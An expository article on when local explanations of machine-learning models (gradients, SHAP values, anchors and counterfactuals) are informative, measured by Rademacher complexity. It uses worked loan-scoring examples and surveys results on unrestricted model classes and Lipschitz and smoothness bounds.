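# How assumptions about a model make local explanations informative

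## What it means for a local explanation to be informative

A local explanation is a statement about why a trained machine-learning model gave one particular output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might list the features of the application that counted most against it, or describe a similar application that the model would have accepted. Most explanation methods work after training and treat the model as a black box, running it on chosen inputs and summarising the results. They can therefore be used with almost any model, including deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees that are too complicated to read. Developers use local explanations to debug models and look for discrimination. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also gives people, under certain circumstances, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that affects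 them.

People who receive an explanation tend to apply it to other cases, such as the next applicant or the same applicant a year later. How far they can justifiably do so depends on what they already know about the model. If they know that the score is a straight-line function of income, they can infer its slope at every income from its slope at one. They can't do this if the score could be any function of income. A developer could plausibly make assumptions between these extremes about a real model, for example that its output changes smoothly or depends on only a few features. Comparing such assumptions requires a test of whether an explanation adds anything to what the receiver already knew.

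### Decision functions and hypothesis classes

The decision function f is the trained model, seen as a function from inputs to a score. An input is a list of d numbers, one for each feature. If the model has to give a label, such as "approve" or "decline", a threshold on the score determines the label. x0 is the input whose output someone wants explained. How the model was trained does not matter here.

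The hypothesis class, F, represents the receiver's prior knowledge. It is the set of functions that the receiver believes the model could be before seeing the explanation. This set is very large if the receiver knows only that the model is differentiable, and much smaller if the receiver knows that it is a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. As the receiver learns more, they rule out some of these functions. The functions that agree with everything the receiver has learned so far are the plausible models.

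### Four kinds of local explanation

A small loan model illustrates all four. It scores an applicant as 2 × income + savings − 12, with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars, and the bank approves applicants who score zero or above. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has saved $20,000 scores 8 + 2 − 12 = −2, so the bank declines.

A gradient explanation is the list of partial derivatives of f at x0:

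∇f(x0) = (∂f/∂x(1), …, ∂f/∂x(d)), evaluated at x0.

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the declined applicant the gradient is (2, 1), so the score rises by two points per extra $10,000 of income and one point per extra $10,000 of savings. Several popular methods are related to the gradient. LIME approximates it by fitting a simple model to nearby inputs, SmoothGrad averages it over a neighbourhood, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path.

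SHAP values divide a prediction among the features. Take any subset S of the features, keep the values they have in x0, and fill in the remaining features from randomly drawn people. The average score that results is v(S). The share of feature j is then a weighted average of what happens to v when j joins a subset that lacked it:

The Shapley value of feature j at x0 is Φj(x0) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], where the sum runs over all subsets S without j.

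The shares add up to f(x0) minus the average score over the whole population. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000 and has saved $30,000. The average score is then 1, and the declined applicant's SHAP values are −2 for income and −1 for savings, which add up to the difference between the applicant's score of −2 and the average. A variant fills in the missing features from people who resemble the applicant on the features in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. The standard software package uses the version with the formula above, known as interventional SHAP.

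An anchor is a rule together with a number, (R, p). The rule R describes a box around x0, possibly without a limit in some directions, and the precision p is the fraction of points in the box that get the same label as x0:

p = P( label of X = label of x0, given that X satisfies R ).

"Income at most $40,000 and savings at most $30,000" is an anchor for the declined applicant. The highest possible score in that box is 8 + 3 − 12 = −1, so the bank declines everyone in it. The anchor's precision is therefore 1, which makes it a perfect anchor. Without the condition on savings, the box also includes people who earn $40,000 and have saved at least $40,000, and the bank approves them. If the bank approves one in ten people in the larger box, the precision is 0.9.

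A counterfactual is an input with a different label. A weak counterfactual can be any such point. Income of $60,000 with savings of $40,000 is one, since it scores 4. A strong counterfactual is the nearest such point, x0 + v, where v solves

minimise ‖v‖ subject to: label of (x0 + v) ≠ label of x0.

For the declined applicant, the nearest approved point is an income of $48,000 with savings of $24,000, about $8,900 away in a straight line. Because this point is the nearest, the bank declines everyone who lies closer to the applicant. Practical software rarely solves the minimisation. Instead, it searches for some nearby point with another label and returns a weak counterfactual.

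Each of these methods involves its own choices. A SHAP user, for example, has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every way of dividing a prediction among features relies on assumptions. But a user who has made all these choices still knows nothing about the model itself, and the hypothesis class is built from assumptions about the model.

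### The definition

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (now titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), proposed a test that works for all four kinds. The receiver starts with the hypothesis class F and first learns the prediction f(x0). The plausible models are then

A = { g in F : g(x0) = f(x0) }.

Next comes the explanation. The plausible models that remain are those for which the same method would have produced the same explanation at x0:

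B = { g in A : explanation of g at x0 = explanation of f at x0 }.

For anchors and counterfactuals, B contains every model in A for which the given explanation would also be true. The definition needs this slight adjustment because one model can have several valid anchors or counterfactuals at the same point.

If B equals A, the explanation is trivial. If B is strictly smaller, so that the explanation rules out at least one plausible model, it is non-trivial. Günther and colleagues ask for more than this before they call an explanation informative: the set B has to be less complex than A, and they measure complexity by a standard quantity from learning theory, the Rademacher complexity. For a set G of functions and a number n of sample points it is

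Rn(G) = E [ sup over g in G of (1/n) · ( σ1 g(x1) + … + σn g(xn) ) ].

We compute the complexity of G by drawing n random inputs x1 to xn from the data distribution and tossing a fair coin for each, which gives labels σ1 to σn of +1 or −1. We then pick the function in G whose outputs best match these labels, record how well they match, and average over many repetitions. Since the labels are random, only a flexible set of functions can match them well. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can reproduce every pattern of labels has complexity 1. A set with a single function has complexity 0, because on average that function agrees with the coin as often as it disagrees.

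An explanation is informative, for a given n, when

Rn(B) < Rn(A).

Since B is part of A, the best match in B can never beat the best match in A. The inequality is strict exactly when random data have some positive chance of producing a pattern that the models in A could follow more closely than those in B can. For this to happen, the explanation must make some previously plausible behaviour away from x0 less plausible. One reason for using this measure is that it takes account of where the data lie. Another is that it can be computed or bounded for many sets of functions.

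The test seems not to have changed in the newer version of the paper, although the title has and the abstract refers to restricting "prediction behavior". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up dated October 2026, still proves its theorems by comparing the same two complexities.

### Trivial, non-trivial and informative

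The simplest trivial explanation is the prediction itself. Suppose the bank explains the score of −2 by pointing out that the score is −2. This explanation comes from the model and is specific to the applicant, so it passes many of the usual tests of faithfulness. But the receiver already knew the score, so B equals A. Günther and colleagues also consider any explanation that does not depend on f trivial, such as one that names the applicant's largest feature value or one that reports the direction in which the data near x0 vary most. An explanation invented without looking at the model is trivial for the same reason.

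An explanation can rule out some models without being informative, as the gradient of a shallow decision tree shows. A tree of depth 3 applies up to three yes-or-no tests to an input, each on one feature. It therefore divides the input space into at most eight boxes and gives a constant output within each, so its gradient at a randomly drawn x0 is zero. This explanation is non-trivial because it excludes the trees that have a cut exactly through x0, where the output may jump and no gradient exists. But for any finite sample, one can take an excluded tree and shift that cut slightly without moving it past any sample point. The new tree has a zero gradient at x0 and gives every sample point the same output as before. The trees that remain therefore match random labels as well as the set of all depth-3 trees does, so the two sets have equal complexity and the explanation is not informative.

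A zero gradient is intuitively uninformative when the model is known to be a tree, because it is expected and rules out none of the interesting possibilities. If the definition required only that an explanation be "non-trivial", it would also be easy to satisfy by adding absurd functions to the hypothesis class just so the explanation could exclude them.

### A worked example

Suppose the hypothesis class is the set of lines through the origin, f(x) = wx, with slope w between −1 and 1. Inputs are distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the point to explain is x0 = 0, and we compute the complexity from one sample point.

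Every line in the class gives the output 0 at x0 = 0, so the prediction excludes nothing and A is the whole class. Now draw a sample point x and toss the coin σ. The best match is the largest possible value of σwx. The receiver is free to choose w = 1 when σx is positive and w = −1 when it is negative, and either way the result is |x|. The average of |x| over the interval is 1/2, so

R1(A) = E|x| = 1/2.

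Then the gradient arrives. It is the slope w itself, which leaves a single line in B. With w fixed, σwx is as often positive as negative, and

R1(B) = E[σwx] = 0.

The explanation reduces the complexity from 1/2 to 0, so it is informative, and the receiver now knows the model's output everywhere. The explanation is still informative with a larger sample, although the starting complexity changes. R2(A) is 1/3 with two sample points, and Rn(A) is close to 0.46/√n for large n, while Rn(B) is always 0.

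An explanation can be informative without identifying the model exactly. Suppose the receiver learns only that the slope is positive. The best match is then |x| when σx is positive and essentially zero when σx is negative, because the best available line in that case is almost flat. The average is 1/4, halfway between the averages for knowing nothing about the slope and knowing it exactly.

Whether the gradient is informative also depends on x0. At x0 = 0.5 the prediction is w/2, so the receiver can double it to get the slope and work out the whole model before any explanation arrives. A already contains just one line, and the gradient is trivial, even though its value is the same as before.

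### The same gradient under different prior knowledge

We now also fix the model as f(x) = x on the same interval, again with x0 = 0, so the prediction is 0 and the gradient is 1. Only the receiver's beliefs about the model vary. The table gives the complexities for one sample point.

| What the receiver knows beforehand | Before the gradient | After the gradient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line with slope 1 and unknown height | 0 | 0 | trivial |
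| A line through the origin, slope between −1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0 | informative |
| A polynomial of degree at most 3, coefficients between −1 and 1 | 13/12 | 7/12 | informative |
| A polynomial of degree at most 10, coefficients between −1 and 1 | 2.02 | 1.52 | informative |
| Any polynomial with outputs between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | non-trivial, not informative |

The figures for bounded polynomials follow from the reasoning in the worked example. The prediction fixes the constant term at 0. Each remaining coefficient can take the sign that makes its term match the coin toss, so a term of degree k contributes the average of |x|^k, which is 1/(k + 1). For degree 3 this gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12. The gradient at 0 fixes the coefficient of x, which removes that term's contribution of 1/2.

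The last row puts no limit on the degree, so for any finite set of labelled points, some polynomial fits them and also matches the prediction and the gradient at x0. The complexity therefore stays at 1, the highest value for functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The complexity of the polynomials of degree 10 can exceed 1 because their outputs can. Günther and colleagues prove both results on polynomials for any number of features, any point in the interior of the input space and any sample size. The proofs for other unrestricted models are similar.

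So whether a gradient is informative depends on what the receiver believes about the model, and cannot be determined from the gradient or the model alone. The model is the same straight line in every row, but a receiver who believes that any polynomial is possible does not know that it is simple. If the developer discloses a limit on the degree and the coefficients, and the receiver has reason to believe the developer, the same gradient becomes informative.

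The table also shows a weakness of the definition, which does not distinguish large reductions in complexity from small ones. The gradient always reduces the complexity of the bounded polynomials by 1/2, which is 46 per cent of the total at degree 3, 25 per cent at degree 10 and only about 12 per cent at degree 100, yet it counts as informative in every case. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the definition settles only whether an explanation transmits information, and they name measuring the amount as the obvious next step. An explanation that counts as informative may therefore remove only a small share of the complexity, although one that counts as uninformative removes none.

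### Does one decision need more than one point?

One might object that local explanations were never meant to meet this standard, since their inventors offered them as the rationale for a single decision. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it accounts for why a particular applicant did not get a loan, even if nobody can reconstruct the rest of the model from it.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions* (2020) takes the individual decision as the thing to explain. It considers a system that denies credit and an explanation that gives large weights to annual income and loan amount. The applicant cannot tell from the weights alone whether changing one of the two would have been enough for approval, whether both would have had to change, or whether even that would have failed. The paper therefore favors counterfactual explanations. Each of these questions is about what the model would do with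 a different application, so even an explanation meant only to account for a single decision has to convey something about f at points other than x0.

Günther and colleagues also point out that all the local explanation methods in practical use examine the model away from x0. Gradients, anchors and counterfactuals use a neighbourhood, and SHAP uses slices through the whole input space. The model's behaviour in those places affects the explanation, so the explanation must restrict which models could have produced it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) independently support this in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, which shows that eight popular methods, including plain gradients, LIME and a common way of computing SHAP values, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they penalise errors. Günther and colleagues add that it is very hard,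 perhaps impossible, to judge the quality of an explanation method formally by looking at each explanation in isolation, so they want to evaluate the method across many points.

This answers most of the objection, though perhaps not all of it. A weak counterfactual is a true statement about one other point, such as that an applicant with exactly these values gets the loan. It counts as uninformative over all continuous functions because a random sample has no chance of hitting that exact point. An applicant who could reach the point would still learn something useful, but applicants seldom can. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, whom the bank advises to raise her balance to $14,000. She expects to get there by earning more and saving $5,000 a year, but by then she will be 34 and her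 income will have changed too. The counterfactual doesn't limit what the model outputs for this new combination of values, so she needs a statement that holds over a region around the suggested point.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is not constructive. The definition can establish that an explanation carries information without identifying what the information is, or how a person or an algorithm might extract it. The paper defends this as an advantage, and for negative results it is one. Because the definition doesn't specify what the receiver is looking for, an uninformative explanation fails for every purpose that depends on the model's behaviour over a region of positive probability. Collecting more explanations of the same sort doesn't help, since the paper notes that its negative results extend to any number of them. For positive results, this is a limitation. A doctor or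 a loan applicant could receive an explanation that passes the test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, which is why the paper treats informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

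## Why explanations of unrestricted models rule out so little

Günther and colleagues prove that, for several very large hypothesis classes, the common explanations do not change the Rademacher complexity. Most of the proofs use the same idea. An explanation depends on how the model behaves in certain places, such as close to x0, and randomly drawn sample points almost never fall there. Günther and colleagues therefore take the plausible model that best matches the random labels and change it in those places until it produces the receiver's explanation, without changing its outputs at the sample points. The altered model matches the labels as well as before. Since this works for every sample and every set of random labels, Rn(B) equals Rn(A).

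The altered function must still belong to the hypothesis class. It always does if the class contains all differentiable functions, but never if the class contains only straight lines, because changing a line's slope at x0 changes its slope everywhere.

### Gradients

Suppose the plausible models are all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and n sample points are drawn at random. With probability 1, none of the points is x0, so some small ball around x0 contains none of them. For any plausible model g, we can construct a function that equals the actual model f within half the ball's radius, equals g outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between. This function has the same gradient as f at x0 and the same outputs as g at every sample point.

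For lines through the origin, the gradient at 0 reduced the complexity for one sample point from 1/2 to 0. For all differentiable functions into [−1, 1], the complexity is 1 both before and after we learn the gradient. Whichever label the coin flip gives, some differentiable function has the known output and gradient at x0 and comes arbitrarily close to that label at the sample point, even if the sample point is only 0.001 away from x0.

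Polynomials need a different construction, because two polynomials that agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere. Nobody can change a polynomial in one place only. The proof relies instead on the fact, noted earlier, that some polynomial of high enough degree fits the prediction, the gradient and all the labels. With one feature between −1 and 1 and x0 = 0, we can see how by adding a single term to g:

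c · x · (1 − x²)^k · (1 − x/x1) · … · (1 − x/xn).

The term is zero at 0 and at every sample point, so adding it leaves the outputs there unchanged. Its slope at 0 is c, which can be any number. The factor (1 − x²)^k equals 1 at 0 and is smaller everywhere else, and a large enough k makes the whole term as small as we like across the interval. A polynomial that stays strictly between −1 and 1 therefore still does after we add the term with a large enough k.

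By Bernstein's inequality, a polynomial that stays within 0.01 of zero on this interval and has slope 10 at 0 must have degree at least 1,000. A receiver who knows that the degree is at most 10 can rule out such additions, which is partly why the gradient is informative for polynomials of bounded degree.

### A noisy line

A class can be simple on a large scale and still leave room for the alteration. The function

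f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

never strays more than 0.01 from the line y = x, and on an ordinary graph it would be hard to tell them apart. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which is 11 at x = 0 and elsewhere ranges from −9 to 11. At about 47 per cent of inputs the slope is negative, although the function rises overall. A receiver who extends the slope at 0 would predict an output of 5.5 at x = 0.5, where the model's output is about 0.495. The prediction also fails very close by: at x = 0.005 it is 0.055, and the actual output is slightly below zero.

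Günther and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, the gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions that stay within ε of a line with bounded coefficients. The earlier proof still works because f and g have the same output at x0 and g lies strictly inside its band, so a short enough piece of f also fits inside that band. A receiver therefore learns nothing from the gradient when certain only that the model is very nearly linear, even though the gradient would reveal everything about a model known to be exactly linear.

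This second receiver still knows a lot about the model. If ε is 0.01 and they see the outputs at −1 and 1, they can draw a straight line between the two and know every output in between to within 0.02. A gradient is useless to them, because it measures the model at a scale where the noise dominates. Averaging the slope over a wider neighbourhood would recover the trend, but the result would describe a smoothed version of the model.

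### SHAP values

One might expect SHAP to escape this problem, since it averages the model's output over much of the input space. Altering the model near x0 no longer suffices. The formula for two features shows what SHAP values do depend on. For an applicant with income a and savings b, the share of income is

Φ = ½ · [ f(a, b) − E f(X, b) + E f(a, Y) − E f(X, Y) ],

where X and Y are the income and savings of a randomly drawn person. The receiver already knows f(a, b). The other three terms are averages: over people with savings of exactly b, over people with income of exactly a, and over everyone. The first two cover only a pair of lines that cross at x0. With more features the pattern is the same, because every average except the overall mean holds at least one feature at its value in x0. SHAP values at x0 therefore depend only on the overall mean and on points that share at least one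 coordinate with x0. If the features vary continuously, a random sample point has no chance of sharing one.

Günther and colleagues use this to show that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth with outputs between −1 and 1. A tree can be made to fit random labels by setting its output to the label in a tiny box around each sample point. Each box must be small enough to avoid every point that shares a coordinate with x0. These changes shift the mean output slightly, which can be corrected by adjusting the output in a rectangle elsewhere. With ten sample points and a probability of 0.0001 for each box, the mean moves by at most 0.002, because no output changes by more than 2. A change of 0.02 across a rectangle with probability 0.1 is enough to offset this. The new tree has the same SHAP values at x0 and fits all ten labels.

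The proposition covers every tree, but it needs an exception for models that output 1 everywhere or −1 everywhere. SHAP values add up to f(x0) minus the mean, so anyone who knows the prediction can compute the mean from them. If the model outputs 1 everywhere, the mean is 1, and the receiver can conclude that the output is 1 practically everywhere, which leaves no rectangle for the correction. The same argument applies to −1.

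The number of unknowns may also explain why SHAP values restrict the model so little. With ten features, the receiver gets ten numbers computed from 1,023 unknown averages. Assuming that the features contribute separately to the prediction does not help by itself, because Günther and colleagues prove the same negative result for sums of single-feature trees of unlimited depth.

When features depend on each other, SHAP can be uninformative even if the model is known to belong to a quite limited class. Günther and colleagues describe two features that are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The model has mean zero and is constant on each cell of a known grid. Apart from the output in x0's own cell, the SHAP values at x0 depend only on the outputs in cells off the diagonal, where no data occur. Changing those outputs can produce the required SHAP values without affecting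 the output for any input that can occur.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

If an anchor has a precision of 0.9, a tenth of the points in its box are exceptions, but the receiver doesn't know where they are. For example, suppose that 1,000 sample points fall in the box of the declined applicant's rule, "income at most $40,000", and that the coin labels about half of them "approve". A model can fit these labels by approving everyone in a tiny box around each of these 500 points. If each tiny box holds 0.01 per cent of the rule's probability, together they account for 5 per cent. The other 5 per cent of exceptions can go anywhere in the rule's box that has no sample points. The precision is then exactly 0.9, and the model matches the coin's label at every sample point. A deep enough tree can represent this model, so the anchor is uninformative over trees of unlimited depth. The same construction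 works for any precision strictly between 0 and 1, and fails only for perfect anchors.

Such an anchor can still be useful. Someone who receives an anchor with a precision of 0.999 knows that 99.9 per cent of people in the box get the same decision, whichever plausible model is the real one, and an auditor might want to know that. The Rademacher complexity does not reflect this because we choose the best-matching model after drawing the sample, so we can always place the exceptions on the sample points, whereas a real model's exceptions are fixed before the next applicant arrives. Similarly, if the SHAP values reveal that the mean output is 0.98 and no output exceeds 1, then at most 2 per cent of people can have a negative score. So for these two methods, "uninformative" means that the explanation excludes no pattern of labels on a finite sample, though it can still constrain proportions.

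Weak counterfactuals convey less. Trees of unlimited depth and differentiable functions, like continuous functions, can match the one extra point along with any finite random sample, so the complexity stays at 1. According to Günther and colleagues, it also stays at 1 for a counterfactual that makes the smallest possible change to a single feature. For the declined applicant, who earns $40,000 and has saved $20,000, this is an income of $50,000 with the same savings. Since no smaller change to one feature would reverse the decision, the receiver also learns that the bank declines everyone with savings of exactly $20,000 and an income between $30,000 and $50,000, and everyone with an income of exactly $40,000 and savings between $10,000 and $30,000. But a random sample misses these two line segments. A strong counterfactual is informative because it guarantees the same decision throughout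 a ball around the applicant.

### Combining several explanations

Günther and colleagues claim that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. This holds for gradients, SHAP and weak counterfactuals, as long as the number is finite. With 100 gradients, we alter the model in 100 small balls, one around each explained input. With 100 SHAP explanations, the points that share a coordinate with any explained input still have probability zero, and the mean to be preserved is the same for all of them. With 100 weak counterfactuals, there are only 100 more points to match.

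For anchors the claim is false. Suppose one anchor's box contains 10 per cent of the population and has a precision of 0.9, so its exceptions make up 1 per cent of the population. A second anchor for the same applicant has a larger box that encloses the first. It contains 20 per cent of the population and has a precision of 0.95, so its exceptions also make up 1 per cent of the population. The smaller box therefore contains all of them, and everyone in the region between the two boxes gets the same label as x0. Over trees of unlimited depth, neither anchor is informative alone, but the pair is, because together they guarantee the label for a tenth of the population. In general, two sets of models can each be as complex as the original class while their intersection is much simpler.

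This guarantee requires exact precisions. If each precision could be off by one percentage point, up to 3 per cent of the people between the boxes could be exceptions. The user would then have another imperfect anchor, though a better one than either original.

Pooling can also require a great many explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how users or an auditor could check whether a provider has made up its explanations, by collecting the model's decisions and explanations and testing them for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, and that number can become prohibitive when there are many features.

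### Attributions that do no better than guessing

A separate line of work starts from a specific question about the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider users who want to know how the output responds when a feature changes by a given amount. For example, an applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the score, and a developer might ask whether the output near x0 depends on a suspicious feature at all.

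The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a reference population. It is linear if, roughly, its attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of its attributions for each function. The theorems also require the model class to be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x0 with a suitable piecewise linear function further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

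A feature's attribution may not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose a model has one feature, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The model f(x) = x has an output of 0.5 at x0 = 0.5 and a mean of 0, so by completeness the feature's attribution is the difference, 0.5. The piecewise linear model g rises from −1 at x = −1 to 0.6 at x = 0.4, falls to 0.4 at x = 0.6, and rises to 0.5 at x = 1. It has the same output at x0 and the same mean, so the attribution is also 0.5. But increasing the feature from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output of f to 0.6 and lowers that of g to 0.4.

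Suppose a user who sees the attribution of 0.5 answers "it rises" with probability q. The answer is right with probability q if the model is f, and with probability 1 − q if it is g. Bilodeau and colleagues call the guaranteed chance of a correct "yes" the sensitivity, and the guaranteed chance of a correct "no" the specificity, each taken over the worst model in the class. They prove that for any way of reading the attribution,

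specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and says "yes" with probability q achieves exactly this limit, which is what the paper means by "no better than random guessing". The claim is about the worst case and doesn't imply that SHAP users are wrong half the time on the models they encounter in practice. The paper adds that once the question is clear, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better than many attribution methods. In the example, a single run at x = 0.6 answers the question.

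Neither uninformativeness nor failure to beat guessing implies the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is enough to answer questions about sufficiently small changes, since a positive slope means that a tiny increase in the feature raises the output. Yet over all differentiable functions the gradient is uninformative, because the receiver doesn't know how small the change has to be. For the noisy line, for example, the output stops rising at about x = 0.0017. Conversely, if the class contains only piecewise linear functions with at most three pieces and outputs between −1 and 1, the attribution of 0.5 is informative for a large enough sample, because it fixes the mean and such simple functions cannot contain many exceptions. But both f and g belong to this class, so the user still cannot tell whether the output would rise.

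Other impossibility results concern simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which describes its theorem as resting on the opposite assumption to that of Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that one number per feature cannot represent some very simple functions in which a single group of features is correlated. For example, a model might approve an applicant only if two conditions both hold. Failing both conditions then has the same effect as failing one, so two numbers, one per condition, cannot add up to the right effect for failing the first, the second and both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Knowing that a model is simple can make an explanation informative without solving either problem.

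### What the proofs assume

Günther and colleagues assume that the explanation software computes everything exactly, including averages over the whole population. They consider it obvious that approximate explanations can't do better. This needs a separate argument, because an approximation may depend on different points. Software that treats the model as a black box runs it on a finite number of inputs. Any other model with the same outputs on those inputs would get the same explanation, and for any labels on the sample, an unrestricted class contains such a model that fits them. The argument covers LIME, sampled SHAP values, and anchors whose precision the software has only estimated, even if the estimate is 1.

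The results on SHAP depend on the features varying continuously. With ten independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, only one person in 1,024 differs from x0 on all of them, so almost everyone shares at least one feature value with x0. A model that uses these features is a function on a grid of 1,024 cells. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative for functions on a known grid whose cells all have positive probability, provided the sample is large enough, which here means at least 1,023 points. Many loan applications mix continuous and yes-or-no features, and the negative result does not automatically apply to them.

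A more basic limitation of the theorems is that they assign no probabilities to the functions in a hypothesis class. A function that oscillates a thousand times between two applicants counts as much as a straight line if the receiver can't exclude it. A receiver who considered such oscillation possible but very unlikely could learn something from a gradient, and trained models may well be smoother than the worst functions in these classes. The theorems show that a receiver who wants a guarantee has to get it from something other than the explanation, such as a known limit on how fast the model's output and gradient can change, but they do not show that any particular model's gradient is misleading.

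## Limiting how fast the model can change

The uninformative cases so far depend on models that can change abruptly. A developer can rule this out by guaranteeing a limit on how fast the model changes. If the limit applies to the output, it is a Lipschitz constant L:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If it applies to the gradient, it is a smoothness constant β:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

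A small L does not imply a small β, or vice versa. The function x + 0.001 sin(1000x) has slopes between 0 and 2, so L is 2, but its slope drops from 2 to 0 over a distance of about 0.003, and β is 1,000. A straight line with slope 1,000 has β = 0 and L = 1,000. Decision trees satisfy neither bound, because their output jumps at every cut. A bound on L is enough to make counterfactuals informative, but gradients are informative only if β is also bounded.

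### One counterfactual settles a ball

Suppose scores lie between −1 and 1, a positive score means approval, and L = 2. The bank gives a declined applicant a weak counterfactual xC and discloses its score of 0.4. At distance r from xC, the score can be at most 2r lower, so it stays positive within 0.2 of xC and the bank approves everyone there. In general, the label is the same at every point within |f(xC)|/L of xC.

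Günther and colleagues use this ball to prove that the counterfactual is informative for any sample size. There is some chance that all the sample points fall inside the ball and the coin labels each of them "decline". Every model that agrees with the counterfactual gets all of these labels wrong. Before the counterfactual is known, the plausible models include one that gives everyone the declined applicant's score, which gets all of the labels right.

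In the loan model from the first section, the score changes fastest in the direction of its gradient, (2, 1), so L is the gradient's length, √5, or about 2.24 points per $10,000. The weak counterfactual, an income of $60,000 with savings of $40,000, scores 4, so the guarantee covers everyone within 4/√5 of that point, or about $17,900. This radius is exact for a straight-line model, because the nearest declined applicant is that far away. A curved model may be much flatter near xC than at its steepest point, which sets L, so the ball is usually smaller than it could be.

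A receiver who knows L can also draw a ball around x0 before getting any explanation. The declined applicant scored −2, so the bank must decline everyone within 2/√5, or about $8,900. The strong counterfactual gave the same guarantee. A weak counterfactual adds a second ball on the other side of the decision boundary, where the applicant wants to be.

The 32-year-old in the first section needed this because her age and income would have changed by the time she reached the suggested balance. With L and the score at the suggested point, she could check whether her future application falls inside the ball. She would have to combine two years of age and several thousand dollars of income into one distance. This requires the developer to choose a scale for each feature, and a value of L is valid only for those scales. Distances other than straight-line distance can also be used. *Lipschitz Thinking*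 (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of research into such bounds, describes a text classifier that measures distance by the number of edits to the text.

The ball may contain very few other applicants. If two features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.2 contains about one applicant in eight. With ten such features, it contains about one in four million. An auditor who wants to predict decisions on randomly chosen applicants gains almost nothing from this, but an applicant aiming for xC may still get the assurance she needs.

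### Why the score matters as well as the label

If the bank disclosed only that it would approve xC, the score at xC could be 0.4, giving a radius of 0.2, or 0.0001, giving a radius of 0.00005. Since the score could be smaller still, the receiver could be sure of the label only at xC itself. The label alone does lower the Rademacher complexity, because this measure uses scores, and with L = 2 no point within 0.1 of a positively scored xC can score below −0.2. But the bank still declines applicants who score slightly below zero, so an applicant cannot rely on this bound for approval.

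Brau and colleagues conclude that a large lead for the winning class is not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is known and small. They compare an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, with one whose Lipschitz constant is 1, using the same picture. In ResNet-56 the winning class leads the runner-up by 10.2 points, yet a change to the picture of size 0.07 is enough to eliminate this lead. The other network guarantees its label for changes up to a size of about 0.24.

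### Why gradients need a second bound

Günther and colleagues first limited only the size of the gradient, and found that gradient explanations remain uninformative. Suppose there is one feature, L = 2, and the model's output at x0 = 0 is 0. The sample point is 0.5, and its label, chosen by coin flip, is +1. Without the gradient, the best match is a line with slope 2, which reaches 1 at the sample point. The receiver then learns that the gradient at 0 is −2. A plausible model can fall at this rate for a distance of 0.001, then climb at the maximum rate to reach about 0.996 at the sample point. If it turns sooner, it can get as close to 1 as we like, so the gradient does not reduce the best match at all.

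A smoothness constant β prevents such sharp turns. To go from −2 to 2, the slope must change over a distance of at least 4/β. That distance is 0.04 if β = 100. If β = 1, it is 4, so the model cannot complete the turn between −1 and 1.

The same reasoning limits the error when a receiver extends the gradient in a straight line. On the way from x0 to x, after a fraction t of the distance, the gradient differs from its value at x0 by at most β · t · ‖x − x0‖. Adding up these differences along the whole path, over which t averages 1/2, gives

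|f(x) − f(x0) − ∇f(x0) · (x − x0)| ≤ (β/2) · ‖x − x0‖².

At a distance of 0.2, the error is at most 0.02 if β = 1 and at most 2 if β = 100. The second guarantee is useless because two scores between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2. A receiver who tolerates an error of 0.1 can use the gradient up to a distance of about 0.45 if β = 1 and about 0.045 if β = 100.

A receiver can also use the smoothness constant β to work out how far to trust the sign of the gradient. From a positive slope alone, Bilodeau and colleagues' users could conclude only that some small enough increase would raise the output. With β, they could conclude that if the slope is s, the output keeps rising for a distance of at least s/β. The noisy line x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has slope 11 at 0 and β = 10,000, so it must keep rising until at least x = 0.0011, and it actually rises until about x = 0.0017.

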